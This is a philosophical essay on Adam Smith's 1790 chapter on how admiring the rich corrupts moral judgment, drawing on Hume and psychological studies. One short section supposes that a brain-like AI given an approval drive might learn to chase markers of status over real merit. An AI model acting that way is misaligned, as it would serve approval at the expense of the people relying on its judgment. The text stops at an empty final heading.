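# Adam Smith on how admiration of the rich and great corrupts moral sentiments, and whether an approval-seeking AI would follow the same path

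## The chapter and the ideas it relies on

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith described a common fault in how people judge one another, which he called the corruption of moral sentiments. People give wealth and power the respect that wisdom and virtue deserve, and they treat poverty with the contempt that only vice and folly deserve. He wrote a short chapter about this fault for the 1790 edition, the last before his death. There he argued that it also changes the people who want respect, because they learn to pursue whatever others respect.

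Most readers know Smith, a Scottish philosopher, as the author of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), a founding work of economics. He became professor of logic at the University of Glasgow in 1751 and moved to moral philosophy the next year, lecturing to classes of perhaps eighty, most of them about the age of today's secondary-school pupils. His other book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), grew out of the part of that course on ethics, and much of *The Wealth of Nations* grew out of the closing part, on the wealth and power of states.

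In the earlier book Smith wanted to explain how people come to judge conduct and character, first their neighbours' and then their own. He thought these judgments begin in feeling, hence the "sentiments" of the title. Part I deals with propriety, his term for the fit between a feeling and its cause. Its third section covers how good and bad fortune affect these judgments, and why prosperous people win approval more easily than unfortunate ones. In the section's first chapter he argues that onlookers who feel no envy share another person's joy more fully than his sorrow. In the second he uses this to explain the origin of ambition and social rank. The chapter on corruption is the third and last (Part I, section iii, chapter 3).

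Smith states the chapter's thesis in its opening sentence. The disposition to admire the rich and powerful and to despise or neglect the poor, he writes, is necessary to establish and maintain ranks and social order, but it is also "the great and most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments". Smith did not oppose rank, though he seems to if a quotation leaves out the first half, as it easily can. In another passage written for the same edition, he credited the "benevolent wisdom of nature" with making people admire the great so much, because this helps keep society stable. He therefore held that the same habit supports the social order and corrupts moral judgment, so anyone who wanted to remove it would also lose that support. Glory Liu (2023), in *Smith at 300*, reports that undergraduates reading the passage for the first time commonly ask how Smith, of all people, could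 have written it.

### Smith's terms

In ordinary speech sympathy means pity, but Smith used the word for fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy, gratitude and resentment. He reasoned that nobody can feel another person's sensations directly, so an onlooker imagines himself in the other's place and feels a weaker version of what he would feel there. A crowd watching a rope-dancer, for example, will twist and balance along with him. The onlooker's feeling depends more on the situation than on the other person's actual state of mind, so he can feel something that the other person does not. A dinner guest can blush for a rude companion who is not ashamed. This matters when the other person is rich, because onlookers can imagine a happiness that he does not have.

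Sympathy in this sense is not kindness. D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, the editors of the standard Glasgow edition, warn that scholars who knew Smith's economics better than his ethics mistook sympathy for benevolence and wrongly concluded that he wrote one book about altruism and another about selfishness.

Approbation is Smith's word for approval, and he explains it by sympathy. To approve of someone's feeling as suitable to its cause is to notice that we fully share it. We think a friend's laughter at a joke is reasonable if he laughs about as much as we do, but he begins to annoy us if he laughs much longer than we think the joke deserves. We can also approve of a feeling without sharing it at that moment. If we learn that a stranger weeping in the street has just lost his father, we approve of his grief even if we feel very little ourselves, because we know from experience that we would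 share it if we stopped to picture his situation.

The philosopher David Hume, a friend of Smith's, asked how approval, which is always pleasant, could consist in sympathy, when sympathy with grief is painful. If all sympathy were agreeable, he wrote to Smith in July 1759, a hospital would be more entertaining than a ball. Smith answered in a footnote to the second edition by separating two feelings. The onlooker shares the other person's passion, which is painful if the original is, and also perceives that their feelings agree. Approval, he says, consists in that perception, which is always pleasant. Elsewhere in Part I, Smith defines admiration, a word he uses constantly in the chapter on corruption, as approval heightened by wonder and surprise.

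Smith thought that people learn to judge themselves by first judging others. When a person considers his own conduct, he imagines an impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. A person does this when he rereads an angry message the next morning as an outsider would. Smith thought conscience worked this way. His correspondent Sir Gilbert Elliot objected that if conscience merely reflects the attitudes of society, it could never be a better guide than popular opinion. Elliot's letter is lost, so Raphael and Macfie reconstruct the objection from Smith's reply. Smith answered that real onlookers often don't know things that the person himself knows, or see them out of proportion, and that he can imagine a spectator without those defects.

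Smith also distinguishes two desires that are easy to confuse. The love of praise is the desire for other people's favourable sentiments, and the love of praiseworthiness is the desire to be a proper object of those sentiments, whether or not anyone has them. A student who cares only about praise will be delighted with a top mark for an essay that a friend wrote, while one who cares about being praiseworthy will get no pleasure from it and would rather have written a good essay that the teacher underrated. The two desires blend in most people, and Smith thought that a person may not know how much each one motivated him. But he gives a case that separates them. A man who bribes his judges may win his lawsuit, but the verdict can't assure him that he was in the right, so he would never have paid if assurance had been all he wanted. Likewise, people who seek praise by unfair means must want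 it for its own sake.

### How the chapter entered the book

Smith added this chapter in the sixth edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, which appeared in 1790, a few weeks before he died and fourteen years after *The Wealth of Nations*. The first edition had come out in 1759 and a revised one in 1761, and those of 1767, 1774 and 1781 differ little from the second. Smith reworked the whole book for the sixth. In March 1788 he told his publisher that the chief additions would go to the part on the sense of duty and to the history of moral philosophy. A year later he said he had also inserted an entirely new Part VI on the character of virtue.

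In the first five editions, a chapter on Stoic philosophy stood in the same place. Smith argued there that people have little reason to prefer some stations in life so strongly over others, since a person can act well and deserve approval in any of them, and that all conditions are therefore equal to the Stoic sage. For the 1790 edition, he moved part of this material to his survey of moral systems in Part VII, cut part of it, and added the rest to the chapter on ambition. After describing the scramble for rank, the section now turns to the damage it does, instead of to the philosophy for rising above it that followed in 1759.

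Hume had already traced esteem for the rich and powerful to sympathy in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, and Smith followed him in the chapter on ambition, which dates from 1759. That chapter claims that people pursue riches mainly to be noticed and approved of, and it blames the pursuit of social position for a great deal of injustice. The story of the poor man's son, in Part IV, also goes back to the first edition. The boy admires the condition of the rich, labours all his life to reach it, and learns in old age that it was not worth the trouble. In 1790 Smith added the claim that admiring the rich and great corrupts moral sentiments, and he described wealth and virtue as competing directly for the same respect. Raphael and Macfie say that by 1789 he had become "less complacent" about admiration for rank. Scholars disagree about why, and Liu lists among the open questions whether he had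 changed his mind about wealth.

In 1790 Smith also added most of the Part III chapter on praise and praiseworthiness, which bears on the first set of additions. In the second edition he had written that conscience draws its authority largely from the opinion of actual people, even though it often overrules them. He now removed this claim and wrote that the authority of actual spectators and that of conscience, the imagined spectator, rest on principles "different and distinct". Actual spectators influence us because we want praise, and the imagined one because we want to deserve it. Raphael and Macfie attribute the revision to Smith's growing distrust of popular opinion.

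In the same new pages Smith observes that the less sure we are of our own judgment, the more other people's judgments matter to us. Mathematicians can prove their results, and the two greatest he had known, Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, never seemed troubled when the public neglected some of their best work. Poets cannot prove the merit of theirs, and he recalls that Racine gave up writing for the stage after the poor reception of *Phèdre*. He also thought that this difference affects their morals, and that poets form cabals to capture public opinion while mathematicians have little temptation to. These pages, in Part III, may be connected to the new chapter in Part I, with Smith describing in the chapter a public that respects the wrong people and looking in the later pages for a better guide. This is an inference, because he lists both additions among his principal alterations in the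 notice at the front of the sixth edition but does not connect them.

### The argument in outline

Smith's reasoning in the chapter runs through five steps.

1. People want to deserve respect and they also want to receive it. He counts both among the great objects of ambition.
2. Spectators give respect readily to wealth and high station. Only "a select, though, I am afraid, but a small party" steadily admires wisdom and virtue, while most people admire riches and power, usually with no expectation of gaining anything by it.
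3. Respect for wealth and respect for virtue are different feelings, and a careful person can tell them apart. But they resemble each other closely enough that inattentive people mistake one for the other.
4. Two roads therefore lead to the respect that everyone wants, one through wisdom and virtue and the other through wealth and greatness. Anybody can see the attractions of the second, and many take it.
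5. Those who take it model themselves on what they see admired. They copy the manners of the great and even their vices, and some of the ambitious give up honesty, or worse, to get ahead.

The argument would be much weaker without the resemblance in the third step. If everyone could always tell the two kinds of respect apart, a rich man would know that people were honouring his house and his carriage, and the honour would be a poor substitute for the esteem he had wanted. The argument is also limited in scope, because Smith expected the roads to virtue and fortune to run close together in the middling and lower ranks, where most people live. His evidence consists of anecdotes of courts, episodes from Roman history, and appeals to what the reader must have noticed. It makes each step plausible, but it can't show how often the whole sequence happens or how strong each effect is.

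### The same question about machines

None of the five steps obviously requires the approval-seeker to be human. They require a learner that finds approval rewarding and an audience that approves of the wrong things. Reward, in this technical sense, is a signal that makes a learner more likely to repeat whatever led to it. A proxy is something that people observe and reward in place of what they care about, as an exam mark stands in for knowledge. Wealth and rank are status proxies when people take them for merit. An approval drive is any built-in motivation that makes other people's approval rewarding in itself. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has proposed a model of the human one. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that could learn roughly the range of things people can. It would learn from a reward function, as some researchers think the human brain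 does, but its programmers would write that function. If they gave it an approval drive and let it learn among people who admire the rich and the great, it might come to pursue the marks of standing instead of merit, as Smith thought people do.

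## Why people admire the rich without expecting anything from them

Smith explains admiration for the rich in the two chapters before the one on corruption. His explanation rests on the claim that people share one another's joys more readily than one another's sorrows, which many readers will think is backwards.

### Joy, sorrow and envy

Smith knew the claim looked wrong, and he conceded a good deal before defending it. We feel something even for a person whose grief is excessive, but only contempt for a man who skips about with a joy we cannot share. Pain is also sharper than pleasure, so we feel even a faint copy of it vividly. And people notice their sympathy with sorrow because they resist it, as when they fight back tears at a play, but they hardly notice their sympathy with joy because they don't resist it.

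Smith claims that an onlooker comes closer to feeling another person's joy than another person's grief, and he gives two reasons. The first is that a man who is healthy, out of debt and easy in his conscience has little to gain from further good fortune, and Smith thought that most people were in this position. The distance from there up to the greatest prosperity is "but a trifle", while the distance down to the worst misery is immense. An onlooker in this state can therefore share a friend's pleasure at a promotion without much effort, but matching the same friend's grief for a dead child is much harder. The second reason is that sharing joy is pleasant and sharing grief is painful, so people resist sharing grief. Smith observes that wedding guests are sincerely merry, while mourners at a funeral often manage only "an affected gravity". People who sit with a grieving friend may even reproach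 themselves for feeling so little and work up an artificial sympathy, which disappears when they leave the room.

The second reason matters more for the argument about wealth. Spectators enter easily into the happiness of the rich because it is pleasant to imagine. The first reason does not explain this, because it depends on a short distance, and spectators imagine the rich as far happier than themselves.

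People admire the rich in this way except when they envy them. In an earlier chapter, Smith says that people sympathise most with small joys and great sorrows. He says a man who rises suddenly in the world can be sure that even his best friends' congratulations are not wholly sincere. If he is sensible, he keeps dressing plainly and pays more attention than ever to his old friends, but this seldom works. They suspect his humility, and his new acquaintances resent having him as an equal.

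This seems to rule out sympathy with the rich, whose good fortune is great. Smith avoids the difficulty by supposing that people do not envy those far above them. The crowd at a triumphal procession cheers heartily, he says, because the mob "never bear any envy to their superiors". He adds that a man who rises gradually, and whom the public expected to rise, provokes little jealousy in those he overtakes. So his theory predicts that people will feel more warmly towards the established great than towards the newly rich. Smith does not explain why distance removes envy, yet his account depends on the claim, because without it people would resent the rich, whom he expects them to admire.

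### The origin of ambition

Smith begins his chapter on ambition by arguing that we display our wealth and hide our poverty because people share joy more willingly than sorrow. He then asks why people want wealth, since a labourer's wages already buy food, clothing and a house and support a family, with something left over for luxuries. He says everybody knows that people sleep no better in a palace than in a cottage. Yet those brought up in the higher ranks would think it worse than death to live as the labourer does, even without having to work. Smith concludes that people want wealth so that others will notice them with sympathy and approval. "It is the vanity, not the ease, or the pleasure, which interests us," he writes, and by vanity he means enjoying the belief that others notice and approve of us.

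The rich man therefore values his riches mostly because he feels that they draw the world's attention and that onlookers willingly share his enjoyment. The poor man is ashamed of his poverty because he expects people either to overlook him or to notice him and feel almost nothing for him. Smith says the poor man is as obscure in the middle of a crowd as he would be shut up at home. Smith grants that being overlooked is entirely different from being disapproved of, but it disappoints the same desire, because nobody can approve of a man they have not noticed.

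Smith supports this with the example of a king who kept his comforts but lost his admirers. After the Romans defeated the king of Macedon, their general Aemilius Paulus led him through Rome in a triumph, and the king seemed stupefied by his misfortune. Yet according to most historians, Smith says, he was to live out his life in ease and safety under Roman protection. He had lost the crowd of courtiers and admirers who used to watch everything he did. Smith makes a similar point about punishments. A brave man can go to the scaffold and keep the onlookers' respect, but the pillory, though much milder, permanently disgraces a gentleman because nobody watching can sympathize with him.

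These cases show that people mind losing esteem very much, sometimes more than pain. Smith goes further than the cases support when he calls notice and approval "all the advantages" of bettering one's condition. His labourer has steady wages and good health, but a labourer who expected illness or a bad harvest would have reasons to want money that have nothing to do with being noticed.

### Kings and disinterested admiration

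Smith traces people's admiration of the rich to a mistake of the imagination. They picture the condition of the great in "delusive colours", as the perfect state they have always daydreamed about. His account of sympathy helps explain the mistake. In the opening chapter of the book, he observes that people pity the dead for the cold and darkness of the grave, which the dead cannot feel, because they imagine their own living selves lying there. Someone who looks through the gates of a great house similarly imagines himself inside with all his present wishes suddenly satisfied, and feels a delight that the owner, who has lived there for forty years, may not feel at all.

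People who imagine that the great are perfectly happy also want that happiness to last. This explains why the misfortunes of kings move them deeply, even though they usually turn away from sorrow, such as a beggar's misery. Smith says that an injury to the great excites ten times more compassion and resentment than the same injury to anyone else. He claims that the execution of Charles I caused more indignation than all the innocent deaths in the civil wars. A stranger to human nature who saw this, he writes, might suppose that pain hurts more, and death is more terrible, for people of high rank.

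Deference to kings has the same source. Smith accepts the philosophical doctrine that kings are the servants of the people, who may obey, resist or depose them as the public good requires. But he says people are naturally inclined to submit to kings for the kings' own sake and to treat a king's smile as sufficient reward for any service. Even a people angry enough to overthrow a king soon relents. Smith attributes the restoration of the monarchy in 1660 to the death of Charles I, and says that pity for James II, after a crowd seized him as he tried to escape by ship, almost prevented the Revolution of 1688. Both events had many other causes, so they illustrate his point but are weaker as proof.

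In Smith's account, people can admire the rich without wanting anything from them. He allows that some people flatter the great in hope of favours, but he thinks they are more often moved by admiration for their situation. One reason he gives is that the great can benefit only a few people, while almost everybody takes an interest in their fortunes. He also denies that people defer chiefly because they see that deference is useful to society, since they can hardly bring themselves to oppose the great even when the good of society seems to require it. In the 1790 chapter he repeats that most admirers of wealth and greatness are disinterested, adding that this may seem "more extraordinary" than the admiration itself.

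Smith thinks people admire the rich without expecting anything from them, so pointing out that they will get nothing would not end their admiration. A person who gets up at dawn to watch a royal wedding on television already knows that the couple will never do anything for her. She may be wrong about how happy they are, and Smith thinks admirers usually are, but he does not expect correcting her to have much effect. People already know that living in a palace does not make anyone healthier, yet he says that the imagination goes on attributing a superior happiness to kings "in spite of all that reason and experience can tell us to the contrary".

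### Hume's account

Hume argued before Smith that esteem for the rich is disinterested. In *Of our esteem for the rich and powerful*, a section of his *Treatise*, Hume (1739) considered three possible causes of this esteem. We might enjoy thinking about the things the rich own, such as their houses, gardens and carriages. We might expect some advantage from the rich. Or we might share their satisfaction by sympathy. Hume thought all three could contribute, and he wanted to know which mattered most.

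Hume took the first explanation seriously, because even the idea of a pleasant thing gives some pleasure. He said this is why the poet John Philips wrote about cider rather than beer. But he thought that when we picture a rich man's fine wines and gardens, we soon picture him enjoying them, and so sympathise with him. People also respect wealth that nobody uses. A miser will almost certainly never spend his money on pleasures, and the power to do so seems real only to him. Hume inferred that people who respect the miser for his money must have caught this sense of power from him.

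Hume argues against the second cause, the expectation of advantage, on the grounds that a rich man can help us but may not want to, and we respect him before we know whether he does. We also respect the rich when they cannot help us. Captors treat a prisoner of war according to his rank, and people honour a man of good family for ancestors who were rich and are now dead. The prisoner is not Hume's best example, since captors had long collected ransoms for wealthy prisoners. A more ordinary example is a man of comfortable means who joins a company of strangers. He treats each of them with more or less respect as he learns how rich they are, although he wants nothing from them and might refuse anything they offered.

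Hume then raises an objection to his own view, that people may be used to getting help from some of the rich and extend their esteem to the others out of habit. He replies that such a habit needs fairly uniform experience, and that among a hundred wealthy men he meets, there is perhaps not one from whom he can expect anything. That was presumably true of Hume, but it would be less true of a tenant whose landlord was also the magistrate and the only large employer in the parish, so his reply is more convincing for some admirers than for others.

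Smith agrees with Hume that people esteem the rich mainly out of sympathy, without expecting to gain from it. Smith's claim that people want wealth so that others will notice them also has a precedent in Hume's *Treatise*, which compares minds to mirrors that reflect one another's feelings. An onlooker shares the rich man's pleasure in his wealth and esteems him for it. The rich man enjoys this esteem, and the onlooker then shares that pleasure too. Hume calls the rich man's pleasure in being esteemed vanity, and says that it is the chief reason people want riches.

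Hume and Smith disagree about where the pleasure of admiring the rich begins. Hume traces it to the real satisfaction that the owner takes in his riches. Smith thinks the spectator can supply all of it by imagining the owner's situation, so a bored or wretched millionaire may attract as much admiration as a contented one. They also explain contempt for the poor differently. Hume thinks the onlooker shares the poor man's uneasiness, finds it disagreeable, and thinks less of him as a result. Smith's onlooker looks away to avoid sharing it, which explains neglect better than contempt.

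Hume was also more hopeful about correcting the mistake. In *Of Qualities Useful to Ourselves*, a section of his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he describes a man fully convinced by experience and philosophy that fortune makes less difference to happiness than people imagine. Such a man may still bow lower to a lord than to a vassal, because wealth is a convenient way of settling precedence, but he does not esteem his acquaintances according to the rents they collect. Hume's man changes his feelings by changing his belief, whereas Smith thought that most people already have the right belief and go on admiring the rich anyway.

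### From shared pleasure to respect

Even if spectators do share the imagined happiness of rich people, this does not explain why they respect the rich. An adult can fully share a small child's delight in a puddle without looking up to the child.

Smith's definitions of approval and admiration suggest an answer, though he does not address the question directly. A spectator who enters completely into a duke's happiness will approve of it as suitable to the duke's circumstances. Because those circumstances are also rare and splendid, the spectator will feel some wonder as well, and Smith defines admiration as approval combined with wonder.

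I don't think this closes the gap, and Smith's own examples show why.

Smith introduces his definition of admiration with the mathematician who untangles a difficult proof and the critic who notices what the rest of us missed. We admire them because they did something we could not, whereas being pleased with a large estate takes no ability. Smith makes nearly the same point in the chapter on joy and sorrow, where a man who controls his grief in a calamity earns the highest admiration, while one who controls his joy in prosperity "seems hardly to deserve any praise". By this standard, spectators should admire the unfortunate man who bears up well, and they have no particular reason to admire the heir. They can also approve of a duke's pleasure without approving of the duke himself.

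Smith used the word "admiration" differently in an essay on the history of astronomy, which Raphael and Macfie think he probably wrote earlier. There it means what people feel for anything great or beautiful, whether or not it surprises them. This sense fits palaces and processions better, but people can admire a palace in this way without respecting its owner. Smith's theory explains deference more successfully. Spectators who think the great are almost perfectly happy, and enjoy the thought, will naturally want to help complete that happiness, which is how Smith explains their eagerness to serve.

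Hume does supply a link in *Of Respect and Contempt*, another section of the *Treatise*, where he defines respect as a mixture of love and humility. The love comes from considering someone's good qualities in themselves, and the humility from comparing them with our own. The same man can therefore inspire respect in an inferior and simple affection in an equal. Good nature produces mostly love because people are not especially proud of it. They are proud of wealth, so seeing it in someone else humbles them and turns their liking for him into respect.

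Smith could have borrowed this idea, but it would have brought back a difficulty he had set aside, which is that comparison also produces envy. Hume recognised this. In a note to *Of Qualities Useful to Ourselves*, he says that another person's prosperity can cause envy and respect at almost the same moment, and he leaves the puzzle to curious readers. Anyone explaining respect for the rich has to say when comparison humbles people and when it embitters them, but Smith only remarks that the crowd does not envy its superiors.

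### Evidence from children

Psychologists have tested whether people favour the rich when they have nothing to gain. In *Children Use Wealth Cues to Evaluate Others*, Shutts, Brey and colleagues (2016) showed pairs of photographs of unfamiliar children to American four- and five-year-olds. The two children in each pair were of the same race and gender, and adults had judged them about equally attractive. One photograph had a picture of an expensive-looking house or possession above it, and the other had a picture of a cheaper or more worn one. The experimenter asked which child the participant liked more, without ever using the words "rich" or "poor". Over eight trials, the 99 participants who completed the task chose the child with the signs of wealth 5.10 times on average, or about 64 per cent of the time, where chance would give 4. The preference was reliable but far from universal, and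 participants at schools serving poorer families showed it as much as the others did.

Shutts and colleagues found the preference again in a second study with new participants and pictures. In a third study, with children aged five to nine, signs of wealth also affected how the children acted towards strangers. Children from poorer families were no less biased than the others.

These results support Smith's claim that the admiration is disinterested, because a child in a photograph cannot give anybody anything. They are weaker evidence about sympathy, because the experimenters asked the children whom they liked, not how happy they thought each pictured child was. Hume's first cause could produce the same result, since new shoes are nicer to look at than old ones. The children did show a stronger preference when the pictures were of possessions (2.76 choices out of 4) than when they were of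 houses (2.34).

Habit might also explain this admiration. *Group Norms Influence Children's Expectations About Status Based on Wealth and Popularity* (2022) reviews several other studies that found that children prefer wealthy peers from the age of four, but it also reports that children expect wealthy peers to share more. A child who has learned at nursery that the child with the most toys often lends them might extend that liking to a wealthy stranger in a picture. Hume answered this objection by counting his wealthy acquaintances, but his answer is weaker for a four-year-old. In one of the studies in the review, four- and five-year-olds preferred to be friends with the child who had more but gave more toys to the child who had less.

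### What adults say and what they associate

Adults often deny favouring the rich, so psychologists also use implicit measures, which infer an attitude from behaviour such as how quickly a person can sort "rich" together with pleasant words. *The rich—love them or hate them?* (Horwitz and Dovidio, 2017) reports three studies with participants who mostly considered themselves middle class. They favoured the rich over the middle class on the implicit measures, but not when asked directly. Comparing the rich with the middle class is useful because a preference for the rich over the poor might only reflect an aversion to poverty. *Dissociation between implicit and explicit attitudes towards the rich* (Zhou and Wang, 2007) reports a similar split in China, where participants expressed a negative attitude to the rich but showed a positive one on implicit measures.

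A sorting task offers no reward for favouring the rich, so narrow self-interest cannot explain the result. Reporting on Horwitz and Dovidio's work, The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggested that many people go easy on the rich because they hope to join them one day. This motive would be selfish in a sense, but it fits what Smith meant by "disinterested", because a person can hope to become rich without expecting anything from those who already are. Smith himself says that the great seem to live the life we have daydreamed about for ourselves.

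The implicit results are weaker evidence of admiration. Someone may associate wealth with good things because films and advertisements present it that way, and such quick associations fall far short of the worship Smith describes. The negative answers people give when asked also count against his view, unless envy or disapproval hides a favourable first response. These studies don't establish whether it does.

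Other work confirms part of the pattern but complicates it. In *Rich or Black?*, Colaco found that adults who sorted pictures of children by wealth associated the wealthier ones with good things, whatever their race. Mattan and Cloutier (2020) used data from 767 people in a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts a study's plan before the results are known. Men showed more implicit bias towards the wealthy than women did, but their predictions that income would alter this difference failed. Smith's account of joy, sorrow and envy does not explain why men and women would differ.

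## How wealth comes to be mistaken for merit

People can enjoy the sight of wealth without damaging their moral judgment. A visitor can love a duke's gardens and still think the duke a fool. In Smith's account, the damage starts when the visitor mistakes this pleasure for the respect owed to wisdom and virtue, and begins to think well of the duke.

### Two roads and two portraits

Smith writes that young people expect being respectable and being respected to go together. They soon find that the world often pays more attention to the rich and the great than to the wise and the virtuous, and that it often despises the vices of the powerful less than the poverty of the innocent. He therefore describes two roads to admiration, one through wisdom and virtue and the other through wealth and greatness.

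Smith says that virtue and wealth are two roads leading "equally" to admiration, which can't be quite right on his own terms. In the sentence before, he says that ambitious people want to deserve admiration, to acquire it and to enjoy it. Money may bring a man admiration, and he may enjoy it for a while. But Smith never suggests that money could make him deserve it, so the roads are equal only for someone who has stopped asking whether he deserves what he gets.

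Smith then compares the two characters to two portraits that a person might copy. The portrait of pride and greed is "gaudy and glittering in its colouring", and it catches every wandering eye. The portrait of modesty and justice is more correct and more beautiful in its outline, but hardly anyone except a careful observer notices it, though both are in plain view. Similarly, a guest at a party can see within seconds that a man has an expensive watch, but may need years of acquaintance to learn whether he pays his debts.

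Liu points out that Smith does not say that one road is strictly better than the other or explicitly recommend either character. But Smith makes his preference clear by calling one character "proud ambition and ostentatious avidity" and the other "humble modesty and equitable justice".

Smith says the steady admirers of virtue are chiefly the wise and virtuous themselves. By "steady," he leaves room for others to admire virtue now and then, as people do when they read about a cleaner who handed in a bag of cash. Someone who pursues virtue can therefore expect a small audience, mostly of people who pursue it too.

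### Two feelings that look alike

Smith says it takes "no very nice discernment" to tell respect for virtue from respect for wealth, where "nice" has its old sense of fine or exact. But he compares the two feelings to faces that differ in some features and yet are so nearly the same in "the general air of the countenance" that inattentive people are very apt to confuse them.

Smith never lists the features that distinguish respect for merit from respect for wealth, though his theory of approval suggests what they might be. When a judge turns down a bribe, a spectator sympathizes with her motive and approves of her conduct. When a banker buys an island, the spectator shares only the imagined pleasure of being there. Yet he may behave in much the same way towards both. He is pleased to be introduced, listens closely, laughs a little too readily and hopes they will think well of him. If he notices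 only that he looks up to the banker, he can easily suppose that he must have found something to admire in the banker's character.

The word "respect" makes the confusion easier because it covers several attitudes. Joyce (2012), in *Adam Smith*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Recognition respect is what we owe every person simply for being a person, and appraisal respect is what people earn by their character and conduct. Joyce finds both in Smith, though he did not name them separately and often used "respect" and "esteem" interchangeably. She argues that people who take rank for moral worth give the rich esteem they have not earned and deny the poor the recognition owed to everyone. For example, a shop assistant who looks past a shabbily dressed customer fails to treat her as someone with a claim on his attention, even though he has not judged her character.

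Darwall's distinction explains well what the poor lose. It fits a spectator's feeling for a duke less well, because that feeling isn't owed to everyone and the duke did nothing to earn it. The feeling seems like appraisal respect only to the person who has it, and only if they don't examine it carefully, which is more or less Smith's point.

### Equal merit and unequal respect

Smith gives several signs that people confuse wealth with merit. When merit is equal, he says, almost everyone respects the rich and the great more than the poor and the humble. He then makes a stronger claim, that most people admire the presumption and vanity of the rich much more than the "real and solid merit" of the poor. If he is right, a vain rich man will often win more admiration than a better man without money.

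Smith says that people also view a dissolute man of fashion with much less contempt and aversion than a dissolute man of lower rank. A poor man's single lapse from temperance commonly causes more resentment than a rich man's constant and open contempt for the rules. Today, an heir who spends every afternoon drinking at his club may get a reputation as an eccentric, while people cross the road to avoid a man drinking on a bench. Smith adds that vice and folly can completely degrade even a man of high rank, but only when they are very great.

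Amid these complaints, Smith makes a concession that can seem to weaken them. He writes that it is scarcely agreeable to good morals, "or even to good language", to say that mere wealth and greatness deserve our respect apart from merit and virtue. But because they almost always receive it, he says we may consider them "in some respects, the natural objects of it".

How much Smith concedes when he calls wealth a "natural" object of respect depends on what he means by the word. In the pages on praise that he wrote for the same edition, he describes the praiseworthy person as the "natural and proper object of praise". In the chapter on corruption, he leaves out "proper" when he describes wealth, though he had used it a little earlier to say that vice and folly are the only proper objects of contempt. Joyce reads Smith's view of rank as a description of what people admire, not what they ought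 to admire, and the omission supports her reading.

Still, "natural" means more here than "common". In Smith's account, this respect grows out of ordinary sympathy, and society needs it. Smith seems to have thought that healthy people can expect to feel respect for wealth but should not trust it, roughly as people with good eyesight see a straight stick look bent in water and know that it is straight.

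### Why rank is easier to see than virtue

Smith returns to the subject in Part VI, while discussing the people we are naturally inclined to serve. He says we tend to respect the great too much and feel too little for the miserable. But he considers the peace and order of society, which respect for the great supports, more important than even the relief of misery. He therefore thinks nature judged wisely in basing the distinction of ranks on the "plain and palpable difference of birth and fortune" rather than the "invisible and often uncertain difference of wisdom and virtue". Ordinary people can see birth and fortune well enough, but even the wise and virtuous can only sometimes recognize wisdom and virtue, and then with difficulty.

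Suppose a country tried to give precedence to its wisest citizens. Each candidate would have supporters whom nobody could prove wrong, and the argument would start again whenever someone died. People argue much less about who is the eldest son or who owns the big house, because these facts are easy to check. A bread queue works for a similar reason. Serving people in order of arrival keeps the peace because everyone can see who came first, even though someone hungrier may have to wait.

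Smith says here that the fine discernment of the wise is barely enough, but in the chapter on corruption he says that telling the two kinds of respect apart takes no fine discernment. These claims appear to conflict, but the chapter is about distinguishing feelings, while Part VI is about judging people. Anyone who thinks about it can tell that being awed by a palace is unlike trusting an honest friend. It is much harder to know whether a stranger is honest. A person can therefore respect the wrong people because he has misread his own feelings, or because he knows very little about those people beyond their clothes and address.

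### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows how far poor information alone could produce the mistake. It is an illustration and not Smith's own. Suppose that an observer wants to estimate somebody's merit on a scale where 0 is average. She has a starting guess of 0 and two signals, the person's rank and what she has seen of the person's conduct. She averages all three, and she weights each by its precision, which is a statistician's measure of how reliable a signal is. (Formally, precision is one divided by the variance, so a signal whose errors are typically twice as large has a quarter of the precision.)

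The starting guess has a precision of 1, and so does rank, which everyone can see equally well. The precision of conduct, *p*, depends on how closely the observer looks. It is 0.25 if she is inattentive and 4 if she is attentive. Her estimate is then

(1 × 0 + 1 × rank + *p* × conduct) ÷ (1 + 1 + *p*).

Person A has high rank (+2) and behaves rather badly (−1). Person B has low rank (−1) and behaves well (+2).

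| Observer | Estimate of A | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive (*p* = 0.25) | (2 − 0.25) ÷ 2.25 = 0.78 | (−1 + 0.5) ÷ 2.25 = −0.22 |
| Attentive (*p* = 4) | (2 − 4) ÷ 6 = −0.33 | (−1 + 8) ÷ 6 = 1.17 |

The inattentive observer puts A well above B, and the attentive one reverses the order. Both use the same rule, and neither wants anything from A, so a machine that judged people by the same rule and the same signals would make the same mistake. The order changes when *p* equals 1, the precision of rank, where A and B both score 0.33. An observer who sees some of a person's conduct will still get the order wrong if she sees it less clearly than rank.

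The example also fits Smith's remark that vice must be very great before it degrades a high station. The inattentive observer would rate A above average until his conduct fell to −8, while the attentive observer rates him below average at −1.

But the model leaves out much of what Smith describes. In the model, a given fault lowers a rich man's score and a poor man's by the same amount, and the rich man only starts higher. Smith says people feel less contempt for the same fault in a rich man. Rank also counts in the model only as evidence of merit, so an observer who already knew how much merit each person had would give rank no weight. Smith says nearly everyone still respects the rich more when merit is equal.

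The example's largest omission is the confusion of one feeling with another. The observer in the example makes a sensible estimate from the information she has, whereas Smith's inattentive observer may not be estimating anything. He sees the carriage, feels a warm deference towards the man inside, and mistakes this feeling for esteem. More facts about the man's conduct might not help, because the observer may already know them.

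Liu treats this as the central problem of the passage. She reads it as a problem of knowledge that belongs to human psychology in general, not only to modern commercial societies. When we notice that we respect someone, she asks, how do we know whether we are responding to wealth or to true wisdom and virtue? On her reading, an employee who says he admires the company's owner for her judgment may sincerely believe it, even if he is responding to her wealth.

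One way to check is to imagine the fortune gone. If the owner's opinions about politics would seem ordinary coming from a bus driver, some of the respect was for the money. This works well enough for political opinions, which have little to do with running a company. It works badly for her business judgment, because she may have made her fortune by being good at business, so imagining it away removes some of the best evidence of her ability. The check also relies on imagination, which Smith thought was what misled people about the rich.

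Liu's question is therefore hard to answer in mixed cases, which are probably most cases. Smith thought people could answer it fairly easily in clear cases if they asked it, so there he seems to have blamed inattention more than any limit on what people can know.

### Richer clothes and judgments of competence

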